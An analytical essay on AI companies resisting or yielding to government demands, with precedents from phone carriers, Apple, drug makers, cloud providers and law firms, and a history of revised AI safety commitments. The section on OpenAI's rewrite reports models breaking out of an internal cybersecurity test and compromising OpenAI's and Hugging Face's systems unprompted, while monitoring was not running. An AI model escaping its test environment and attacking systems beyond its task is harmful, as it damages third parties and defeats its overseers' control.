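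A company can raise R on purpose. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses. Because it said this publicly, giving in would look much worse, and an official deciding whether to threaten it again has to take that into account. The pledge could also make it harder for the company to drop a limit later for good reasons.

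The same demand can produce different answers because companies differ so much in what they stand to lose or gain by refusing. SpaceX sells rocket launches to the Pentagon and NASA, so the government could punish it over Grok's usage policy by threatening far more than an AI contract. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also have large government businesses. A start-up may have little government revenue to lose, but losing a few frightened customers could put it out of business. Anthropic had fast-growing private sales, a small government business and a reputation built on safety. Its survival is weak evidence that a company without those advantages could do the same.

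What a company gains or loses by refusing also depends on its rivals. If every company refused, none would attract customers by standing out, so each would gain less. But the government would find it much harder to punish all its possible suppliers at once, so each would probably lose less too. Companies that coordinated a refusal would also have to worry about antitrust law.

### What a refusal changes when the government can buy elsewhere

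The Pentagon has tried to make sure that one company's refusal never matters again. When Google signed its agreement, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

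Each extra supplier weakens the others' leverage. If each supplier has an even chance of refusing some use and decides independently, the chance that the government has to go without is one in two with a single supplier, one in eight with three, and one in 32 with five. Real companies watch each other, though, and after what happened to Anthropic, each may be less likely to refuse.

Anthropic's refusal still had some effect on the Pentagon. Moving off Claude took about seven months and considerable effort, which might make officials more hesitant to issue another ultimatum. The refusal may also have improved a competitor's contract. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days, while the public was comparing the two companies and Altman was under heavy criticism. If Anthropic had not just given up a contract over the same issue, Altman would have had less reason to go back to the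 department, and the department would have had less reason to agree. Google signed about eight weeks later, when the comparison was less fresh, and reportedly accepted weaker wording than OpenAI's.

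## What happened to other companies that resisted governments

Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old, so it is too early to know whether the company's two limits will last. Phone companies, drug makers, cloud providers and law firms have had comparable disputes with governments since 2001. The cases differ in what the government demanded, what law it relied on, and whether it could get the same thing elsewhere. They also differ in who supported the company and how much of its position the company still held years later.

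### Phone records and emails

In the autumn of 2001 the National Security Agency asked Qwest, a phone company in the western United States, for its customers' call records. Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive, asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal authority. According to a statement his lawyer released in 2006, Nacchio learned that it had none and refused. *USA Today*, which exposed the programme that year, reported that Qwest had suggested going to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that oversees such work. The agency reportedly declined because the court might say no. Agency officials also reportedly hinted that Qwest could lose classified contracts if it refused.

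The National Security Agency managed without Qwest because it could get records from larger carriers. In 2006 the surveillance court began ordering carriers to hand over call records, so a company could no longer refuse simply by asking for legal authority. Two years later Congress gave the companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits.

Nacchio went to prison for insider trading, not for refusing the agency. He claimed that he had expected Qwest to receive contracts when he sold his shares, and that the agency took those contracts away because he refused. The jury never heard the classified evidence, so his claim remains untested. The case against him was substantial anyway, because he had sold about $52 million of stock after his staff warned him that Qwest might miss its targets.

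Yahoo had less room to refuse because a statute authorized the government's orders. The Protect America Act of 2007 let officials order communications companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused and argued in the surveillance court that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment. It lost in April 2008 and appealed. During the appeal, the government asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day and to double the rate every week. At the minimum rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight. It began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August.

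Customers and rivals could not support Yahoo because they did not know it was fighting the case. The appeals court published its opinion in 2009 with the company's name removed, and the public learned it only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. Yahoo's challenge also made it harder for other companies to refuse. The *Washington Post* reported in 2014 that officials had meanwhile used the ruling to persuade other technology companies that such demands were lawful.

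Yahoo's resistance did not last either. Reuters reported in 2016 that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all its customers' incoming email for US intelligence officials, and that its chief executive had decided not to fight the government's order. Yahoo called the report misleading.

### Apple's two disputes over encryption

After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone might erase itself after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple had already given the FBI the backups it held, but it refused to write the software, arguing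 that Congress had never authorised such an order and that the tool would endanger everyone else's phones.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook and dozens of other companies supported Apple in court. But in a Pew Research Center poll that February, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

The day before the hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later it dropped the case. In 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit had started asking its contractors for help only shortly before the government went to court, and that one contractor had nearly finished a method by then. Apple never had to write the software, but the case ended without a ruling that it could refuse.

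The FBI may have had more success pressing Apple in private. Reuters reported in 2020 that, after the FBI objected, Apple had dropped a plan to encrypt iPhone backups so that even Apple could not read them. Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason. Apple introduced such backups in December 2022, as an option called Advanced Data Protection.

British officials objected to the same feature. In January 2025 the Home Office ordered Apple to provide access to these backups, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. It used the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids a company to disclose such an order. The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature to new customers in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off later. Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which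 hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

Apple had help from the US government, which did not want Britain reading Americans' files. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, this time limited to British users. Apple said in October that it still could not offer the feature to new users in Britain.

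Apple never agreed to build a way into encrypted backups. But British customers without the encryption feature have ordinary backups, and Apple can open most of these when it receives a valid legal order. The Home Office therefore got much of what it wanted for these customers. American pressure seems to have protected mainly people outside Britain.

### Drug makers and executions

The dispute over lethal injection drugs is the closest precedent for Anthropic's use limits. American states wanted to buy ordinary drugs for executions, a lawful purpose, and the drug makers objected to that use.

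Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that states used in lethal injections. It planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, so it stopped making the drug in January 2011. States switched to pentobarbital from Lundbeck, a Danish company, which then restricted sales to buyers who signed a promise not to resell it without permission. Later that year the European Union began to require licences to export anaesthetics that could be used in executions. Pfizer adopted its own restrictions in 2016, after which states could no longer buy approved execution drugs openly.

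Contracts could not stop every sale, so some companies sued. Courts treated them very differently:

- In Arkansas in April 2017, the distributor McKesson said prison officials had bought a paralysing drug from it without disclosing what it was for. A state judge barred its use. The Arkansas Supreme Court lifted the ban the next day, and the state executed four men in eight days.
- In Nevada in July 2018, the drug maker Alvogen persuaded a judge to stop an execution hours before it was due, on the grounds that the state had probably obtained a sedative by deception. The prisoner, Scott Dozier, killed himself six months later.
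- In Nebraska in August 2018, a federal judge refused to stop an execution at the request of the German company Fresenius Kabi. He was unwilling to frustrate the wishes of Nebraska's voters, who had restored the death penalty in a referendum two years earlier.

The Nebraska judge reasoned, as Anthropic's critics do, that a supplier should not override a democratic decision. Nebraska's decision was unusually democratic because citizens had voted on that exact question, while no American electorate has voted on autonomous weapons.

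The companies have kept their restrictions for more than a decade, but states have found other ways to execute people. Some bought drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, and passed laws to hide their suppliers' names. Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. Executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 20 in 2016, partly because juries imposed fewer death sentences, and then rose to more than 40 in 2025. The drug shortage delayed some executions and made others more secretive, but determined states could still carry them out.

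### Cloud companies and the Israeli government

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review by the company had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking Microsoft's rules. The company ordered another review, and in September it cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used.

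The Microsoft case is the clearest example of a large technology company holding a military customer to a ban on mass surveillance. Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data. Its reviewers relied on the company's business records, such as accounts and internal messages, which supported parts of the newspapers' story. A cloud company can see how much storage a customer rents and where, yet Microsoft acted only after journalists had found out what the unit was doing. Anthropic sees much less of how the military uses Claude Gov.

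The effect on Israel was limited. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centres within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military and had fired several employees who protested against it.

Israel had tried to rule out this kind of interruption in another contract. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a deal worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The same three publications reported in October 2025, partly from leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If they cut off or limited access, they would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Microsoft had also bid, and sources told the reporters that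 its bid suffered because it would not accept some of Israel's demands.

The reported terms go further than an any-lawful-use clause, because they would also protect a customer that breaks the supplier's rules. Google says Nimbus is not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work. If the reports are right, though, Google has little power to stop Israel from using it that way. Some employees objected, and Google fired dozens of them after sit-ins in 2024.

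### The law firms of 2025

Trump targeted law firms, which had no product that the government needed, for their clients, causes and former colleagues. His first full executive order against a firm, on March 6, 2025, named Perkins Coie, which had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He suspended its lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to review their contracts with the firm. Similar orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey followed within five weeks. Government contractors would have had to disclose whether they had hired the firms that later sued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. That requirement threatened the firms' private business, much as Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic threatened Anthropic's a year later.

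Paul Weiss settled six days after Trump issued an order against it. The firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Brad Karp, the firm's chairman, told staff that it could not survive a long dispute. He thought that even winning in court would not help, because clients would still see the firm as unwelcome in Washington. Eight more firms settled before Trump had issued any order against them, bringing the total promised to $940 million.

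The other four firms with orders against them sued, and judges blocked parts of the orders within days. All four won final judgments in May and June 2025. Howell (2025) found in the Perkins Coie decision, *Memorandum Opinion*, that no president had issued such an order against a law firm before. Judge John Bates, a Republican appointee, wrote in *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that Trump's order targeted Jenner "because of the causes Jenner champions". Judge Richard Leon, another Republican appointee, ruled for WilmerHale and summarised the order's message as "If you take on causes disfavored by President Trump, you will be punished!", in an opinion quoted by Cooley, a law firm that had represented Jenner.

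These firms had broad support. More than 500 other law firms signed a brief for Perkins Coie, and ACLU of D.C. filed another with groups that included the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the conservative Rutherford Institute. On appeal, the free-market Washington Legal Foundation argued that "Markets and Madison point in the same direction" (*WLF Urges D.C. Circuit to Strike Down Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*, 2026). Eighteen scholars compared the orders with the methods of governments in democracies that are weakening, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026).

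On March 2, 2026, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss its appeal. WilmerHale called this "clearly the right" decision in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. The government reversed course the next day, and two weeks later the court let the appeal continue. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the government asked the judges in April to consider each section of the orders separately, so that some could stand even if others were struck down.

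At the May 14 hearing, the government's lawyer focused on security clearances, arguing that judges cannot review a president's decision to withdraw one, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). This argument seems to be the government's best chance of a partial win. Paul Clement, the firms' lawyer, replied that the independence of the legal profession was at stake. Stephen Gillers, a New York University professor quoted in the article, found Clement more persuasive.

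If the D.C. Circuit allows only the clearance suspensions, the law firms' result will resemble Anthropic's. Judges will have blocked the broad attack on private business but left a narrower penalty that officials justify on national security grounds. Losing clearances would still hurt a firm whose clients need lawyers with access to classified material. By May 2025, the government had suspended the clearances of one Jenner lawyer and two WilmerHale lawyers.

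The firms that sued seem to have done better than the firms that settled, though by less than their record in court suggests. By June 2025, 11 companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and McDonald's, were reportedly moving work towards firms that had fought or away from firms that had settled. Several prominent partners left Paul Weiss, which had settled. But the legal commentator David Lat said in mid-2026 that things had not turned out so badly for the firms that settled, according to *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026). Masnick, a fierce critic of the settlements, adds that it was unclear how much of the promised work the firms had done, and that the deals had since led to new conflict with Trump.

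The firms that settled and the firms that sued also already had different kinds of business. Many of those that settled earn most of their money from corporate deals, which often need federal approval, and clients can quickly take such work elsewhere. Susman Godfrey specialises in trials, so fighting in court may have advertised its services. The comparison therefore cannot show that Paul Weiss would have prospered if it had sued.

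The orders also affected firms that Trump never named. Reuters examined the websites of the 50 highest-earning firms in July 2025 and found that 17 had edited what they said about free legal work in areas such as immigration. It also found that far fewer large firms were challenging government policies in court. The orders changed the behaviour of much of the profession even though every trial judge found them unconstitutional, and the four court victories did not reverse the change.

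### The cases side by side

| Case | What the government wanted | Legal means | The government's other route | Who backed the company | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | Customers' call records | None, only a request | Larger carriers | Nobody, while it was secret | Court orders replaced requests from 2006 |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Help with monitoring people abroad | Statute, secret court, threat of fines | None for Yahoo's own accounts | Nobody in public | Lost; reportedly scanned all incoming email in 2015 |
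| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Software to help unlock a phone | Court order under a 1789 law | A contractor's method | Technology companies; a minority of the public | Apple never wrote the software; no ruling |
| Apple and the UK, since 2025 | Access to encrypted backups | Secret order under a 2016 law | Ordinary backups | US officials, privacy groups | Feature unavailable to new British users in October 2025 |
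| Drug makers, since 2011 | Drugs for executions | Ordinary purchases, secrecy laws | Compounding pharmacies, other methods | Campaigners, EU export rules | Restrictions survive; executions have risen |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Storage and AI for surveillance | Commercial contract | Another cloud company | Protesting employees, campaigners | Some services withdrawn, other military work kept |
| Google and Amazon, since 2021 | Cloud services the supplier cannot restrict | Reported contract terms | Rival bidders | Not applicable, as both accepted | Little power to enforce their own rules |
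| Law firms that sued, 2025 | An end to disfavoured work | Executive orders | Not applicable | Over 500 firms, groups from left and right | Won in four trial courts; clearances the main issue on appeal |
| Law firms that settled, 2025 | Free legal work, changes of policy | An order or the fear of one | Not applicable | Few in public | Avoided or ended the orders; later conflict over the deals |

### What seems to protect a company

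Companies did best when officials had weak legal authority and had to defend it in open court. Qwest could refuse because the agency had brought no order. The law firms won emergency rulings within days because no statute allowed Trump to punish them. But a court hearing can make a company's position worse. Yahoo argued before judges twice and lost both times, and the government then used the ruling against other companies. Anthropic took the same risk in the D.C. Circuit and lost in September, which gave every federal agency a broad reading of Section 4713 to use.

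When the government can get what it wants elsewhere, a company's refusal achieves less, as the Pentagon showed by replacing Claude. But having an alternative can also protect the company, because officials have less reason to force it to comply. The FBI dropped its case against Apple once it had another way into the phone, and the National Security Agency could leave Qwest alone while it collected other carriers' records. By contrast, only Yahoo could hand over its customers' messages, and the government threatened it with ruinous fines.

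Anthropic and the law firms do not fit this pattern. The Pentagon had OpenAI's agreement within hours and designated Anthropic anyway, and the government could always hire other lawyers. In both disputes officials attacked the companies' politics, and having a substitute available does little to protect a company that officials want to make an example of.

The importance of public support is harder to assess. Most Americans sided with the FBI against Apple, and most supported the death penalty while drug makers were restricting sales, yet Apple and the drug makers maintained their refusals. Support from other companies may matter more because they can supply briefs, lawyers and customers. The law firms that resisted had that support, but nine other firms still settled. Rachel Cohen, a lawyer who left one of the firms that settled, and the law professor Kevin Cope described the firms' position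 as a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would have been safer if all of them had resisted, but each had reason to settle if it expected the others to settle. AI companies competing for Pentagon contracts have a similar problem.

A company with customers in several countries can sometimes use one government against another. The US government helped Apple against the British government, and European export rules gave drug makers a legal reason to refuse to supply American prisons. Apple could also withdraw one feature from Britain without abandoning its main business. Anthropic has no such option against the United States, because it is based there and US officials can stop its exports. A large foreign market can also make a company easier to pressure. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' cloud data to a company owned by a Chinese provincial government, because Chinese law required local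 storage and Apple wanted to keep selling there. Google and Amazon reportedly accepted Israel's terms even though they have customers all over the world.

All these conclusions rest on a skewed sample, because secret compliance seldom leaves a public record. Yahoo's court challenge stayed secret for about five years, and its reported email scanning became known only because former employees talked to Reuters. The British order to Apple became public only because someone leaked it. Other companies may have received and obeyed similar British orders, and the law would forbid them to tell their customers.

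The missing cases probably make resistance look more common than it is. They could also hide some successes, because an official may quietly drop a request after a company firmly refuses it in private. Nobody can calculate from the public record how often companies refuse governments or how often refusing works.

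## How AI companies' policies and safety promises have changed

Published rules leave a better record than private requests because anyone can compare old and new versions. AI companies have rewritten their rules often since 2018. The versions show what changed and when, but seldom why. Four causes could explain most of the changes: government pressure, competition, the company's own commercial interest, and new evidence about the technology. Government pressure and commercial interest are easy to confuse because a government can also be a customer. Here, a demand or a threat counts as government pressure, and the prospect of a contract counts as commercial interest.

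### Bans on military use

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. When employees learned of the contract in early 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". Around a dozen resigned. Google announced on June 1 that it would not renew the contract, and six days later Pichai published AI principles. He promised Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

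Google's employees forced this change, although the government and the managers hoping for more defence work wanted Google to stay. None of the four causes explains the change well.

Google ended the pledge after six years and eight months, when it removed its list of prohibited applications on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Trump had returned to office two weeks earlier, but there is no public evidence that his administration asked for the change. Google also had an older commercial reason. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and by 2025 its rivals were selling AI to the military.

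OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses ended sooner, on January 10, 2024. Its new usage policies still prohibited developing or using weapons. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Commercial interest is the simplest explanation, since the company wanted to do work that its old rule seemed to forbid. By December it had a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

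Meta kept its licence's ban on using Llama models for military purposes or espionage, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US defence and intelligence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta could not stop them because it publishes Llama's weights, so the ban restrained only users who cared about the licence, among them American agencies. The Chinese case may have embarrassed Meta into acting, or given it a good argument for something it already wanted to do.

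OpenAI and Meta loosened their rules under Joe Biden, and Google did so under Trump, which suggests that no single administration's threats drove all three changes. The companies had military customers in mind, and no official is known to have threatened any of them.

Anthropic's usage policy is the clearest case of one changing under government pressure. In June 2024 the company let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but kept its bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its military policy also permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic loosened the policy at least partly to meet the Pentagon's demands in the fall of 2025. The public dispute over the two remaining limits has drawn attention away from how much the company had already conceded.

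### Promises made to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies promised, for example, to test models before release, protect their weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

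A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The rubric measures disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would get no credit. Some of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023, which several of the companies never built. The researchers' more basic criticism was that the companies made their promises to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public. The wording was also often too vague to establish what a company had to do. In the earlier inequality, p × C > G, this means that p, the chance of being held to account, was very low from the start.

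The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies signed later.

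This promise was easy to check, because a framework either exists or doesn't. METR lists twelve developers that have published one, against twenty signatories. Google DeepMind (2025) published a revised version of its framework on February 4, days before the Paris summit, and linked it to the Seoul commitments. Google loosened a limit on use the same day by dropping its weapons pledge, so the changes don't fit a single story about companies abandoning their principles.

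*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. This is a demanding outside standard, and a company can score badly on it while keeping every promise it made in Seoul.

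A company's compliance with its safety framework is harder to judge than the framework's text. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a full safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of violating the Seoul commitments, in which signatories had promised to be transparent about their testing. Google said it was meeting the commitments, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

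### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The most disputed revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates the plans Anthropic would carry out regardless of what others did from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

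| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If a model in training needs security that Anthropic lacks | "we will pause training" until the security is in place | No general promise to pause |
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever the required safeguards are missing | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Anthropic may go ahead after explaining why in a Risk Report |
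| Who approves a decision that relies heavily on what rivals are doing | The board approves any change to the policy, after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report |

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay do not cover the situation that worries people most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that situation, Anthropic has promised to explain itself but has not promised to stop. Even its promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only while it believes that the lead is significant.

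Other parts of the policy became stricter. It now requires Risk Reports, and an outside reviewer must examine any that cover a highly capable model and have significant redactions. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, an April update let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another April update clarified that the company "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification doesn't replace the old promise.

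thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critical blog post, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic did follow its own procedure for amendments, and a footnote in the old policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without them. But in version 3.0 the company conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It rewrote the rule before the exception applied. People who had relied on the promise to pause have a reasonable complaint, even if Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend it.

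### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum the same day, February 24. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes that Anthropic's announcement did not mention the Pentagon's campaign.

The ultimatum itself can't have caused the revision. Anthropic's board had to approve the new policy after consulting the trust, and the company published it with a first Risk Report and a safety roadmap, which would have taken more than an afternoon to write. But the pressure had begun months before. Albergotti (2026) reported on January 16, in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, that Hegseth had Anthropic in mind when he attacked models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Anthropic's leaders could have wanted to look less rigid to Washington.

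If Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training because of pressure from Hegseth, it was an odd concession. Hegseth wanted to use Claude for surveillance and weapons work without a supplier's limits. He had not asked about the promise, which did not prevent those uses. Two days after the change, Amodei publicly refused to weaken the limits Hegseth had asked about.

Anthropic (2026) gave its own reasons for the change. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear warnings, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge and the slower studies remained inconclusive. It also said that some of the safeguards it would need later might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Finally, it blamed an "anti-regulatory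 political climate", so its stated reasons included the government's failure to regulate.

Anthropic's executives talked more about rivals. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had spoken of "commercial pressure" on a podcast. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Economists call binding oneself in this way a credible commitment.

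Anthropic's safety tests suggest another reason for the timing. On February 10, two weeks before the revision, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The next threshold above that one would have required much stronger security. Anthropic had already built new filters against biological weapons to comply with the old policy in May 2025, but it was now approaching the point where compliance might mean stopping. Abiri's warning that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient fits this revision better than his own example of OpenAI's advertising.

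Outsiders can't separate competition from commercial interest using the public record, because a company that pauses loses customers to its rivals. "Competitors are blazing ahead" and "commercial pressure" describe the same loss. There is real evidence that the thresholds were hard to measure, but Anthropic could have responded with a more cautious rule instead of a looser one. Pressure from the Pentagon is the least supported of the four possible causes, though outsiders can't rule it out because they haven't seen the board's discussions.

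### What OpenAI and Google reserved the right to do

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause and to OpenAI's decision to drop mandatory tests of whether a model could spread disinformation.

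In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because Google set no conditions on when or how it would depart from the safeguards.

Each company's clause is defensible on its own, but together they create a problem. If three companies each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor releases a dangerous model without them, one careless release by a fourth company could free all three from their promises. OpenAI's last condition limits the damage because OpenAI would have to stay somewhat safer than the worst offender, but that might be a low standard.

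Competition clearly explains these clauses, since they are about nothing else. No official is known to have asked for them.

Google's later revisions went in different directions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, found that the update improved the framework, partly by strengthening a security standard. But it called the new governance section "thin" and noted that Google still relied on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

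### OpenAI's rewrite after Hugging Face

New evidence is easiest to identify as the cause of a policy change when it can be dated. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised parts of its research systems. They then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. On August 7, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and it paused some of the work, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

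OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites these two events as the reason for its new safeguards. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023.

OpenAI accepted immediate disruption to its work while rewriting its safety rules, though changing them just as a product reaches the highest threshold invites suspicion. It paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and required monitoring that uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It had not been running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

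On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating, the company's first for any model. The rating means that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The old framework was therefore partly effective, because its threshold triggered stronger safeguards even while OpenAI was replacing it. Pressure from the US government may have contributed to the change, since the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models in June and OpenAI had reason to avoid the same treatment. But a breach of another company's systems is enough to explain the change on its own.

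| Change | Government pressure | Competition | Commercial interest | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban, 2024 | None known | Possible | Strong | Weak |
| Meta opens Llama to US defence users, 2024 | None known | Strong, including from China | Strong | Possible: Chinese military use |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | None known | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals, 2025 | None known | Strong | Possible | Weak |
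| Anthropic gives up most military restrictions, by 2026 | Strong | Possible | Strong | Weak |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause, 2026 | Possible, undocumented | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| OpenAI adds monitoring and starts its rewrite, 2026 | Possible | Points the other way | Points the other way | Strong |

### Pressure to promise more

By the fall of 2026, governments were asking AI companies for stronger safety commitments. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

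The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none, but their order is awkward. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors have to check. The companies are also choosing, and presumably paying, their own auditors.

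It is hard to say how much pressure the administration had to apply, because the leaders of several of these companies had backed a slowdown earlier that month. A company that wants its rivals to be more careful gives up little by signing a promise that also binds them. Anthropic had another reason to sign, because the same administration was still excluding it from military systems.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI had announced its new monitoring three months earlier, so the suit can't have caused that change, although OpenAI may have expected someone to sue. Unlike Hegseth's ultimatum, a lawsuit requires the government to state its case in public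 and persuade a judge. It may also make companies more cautious about what they publish, because a plaintiff can use a broken promise against them more easily if the promise was specific.

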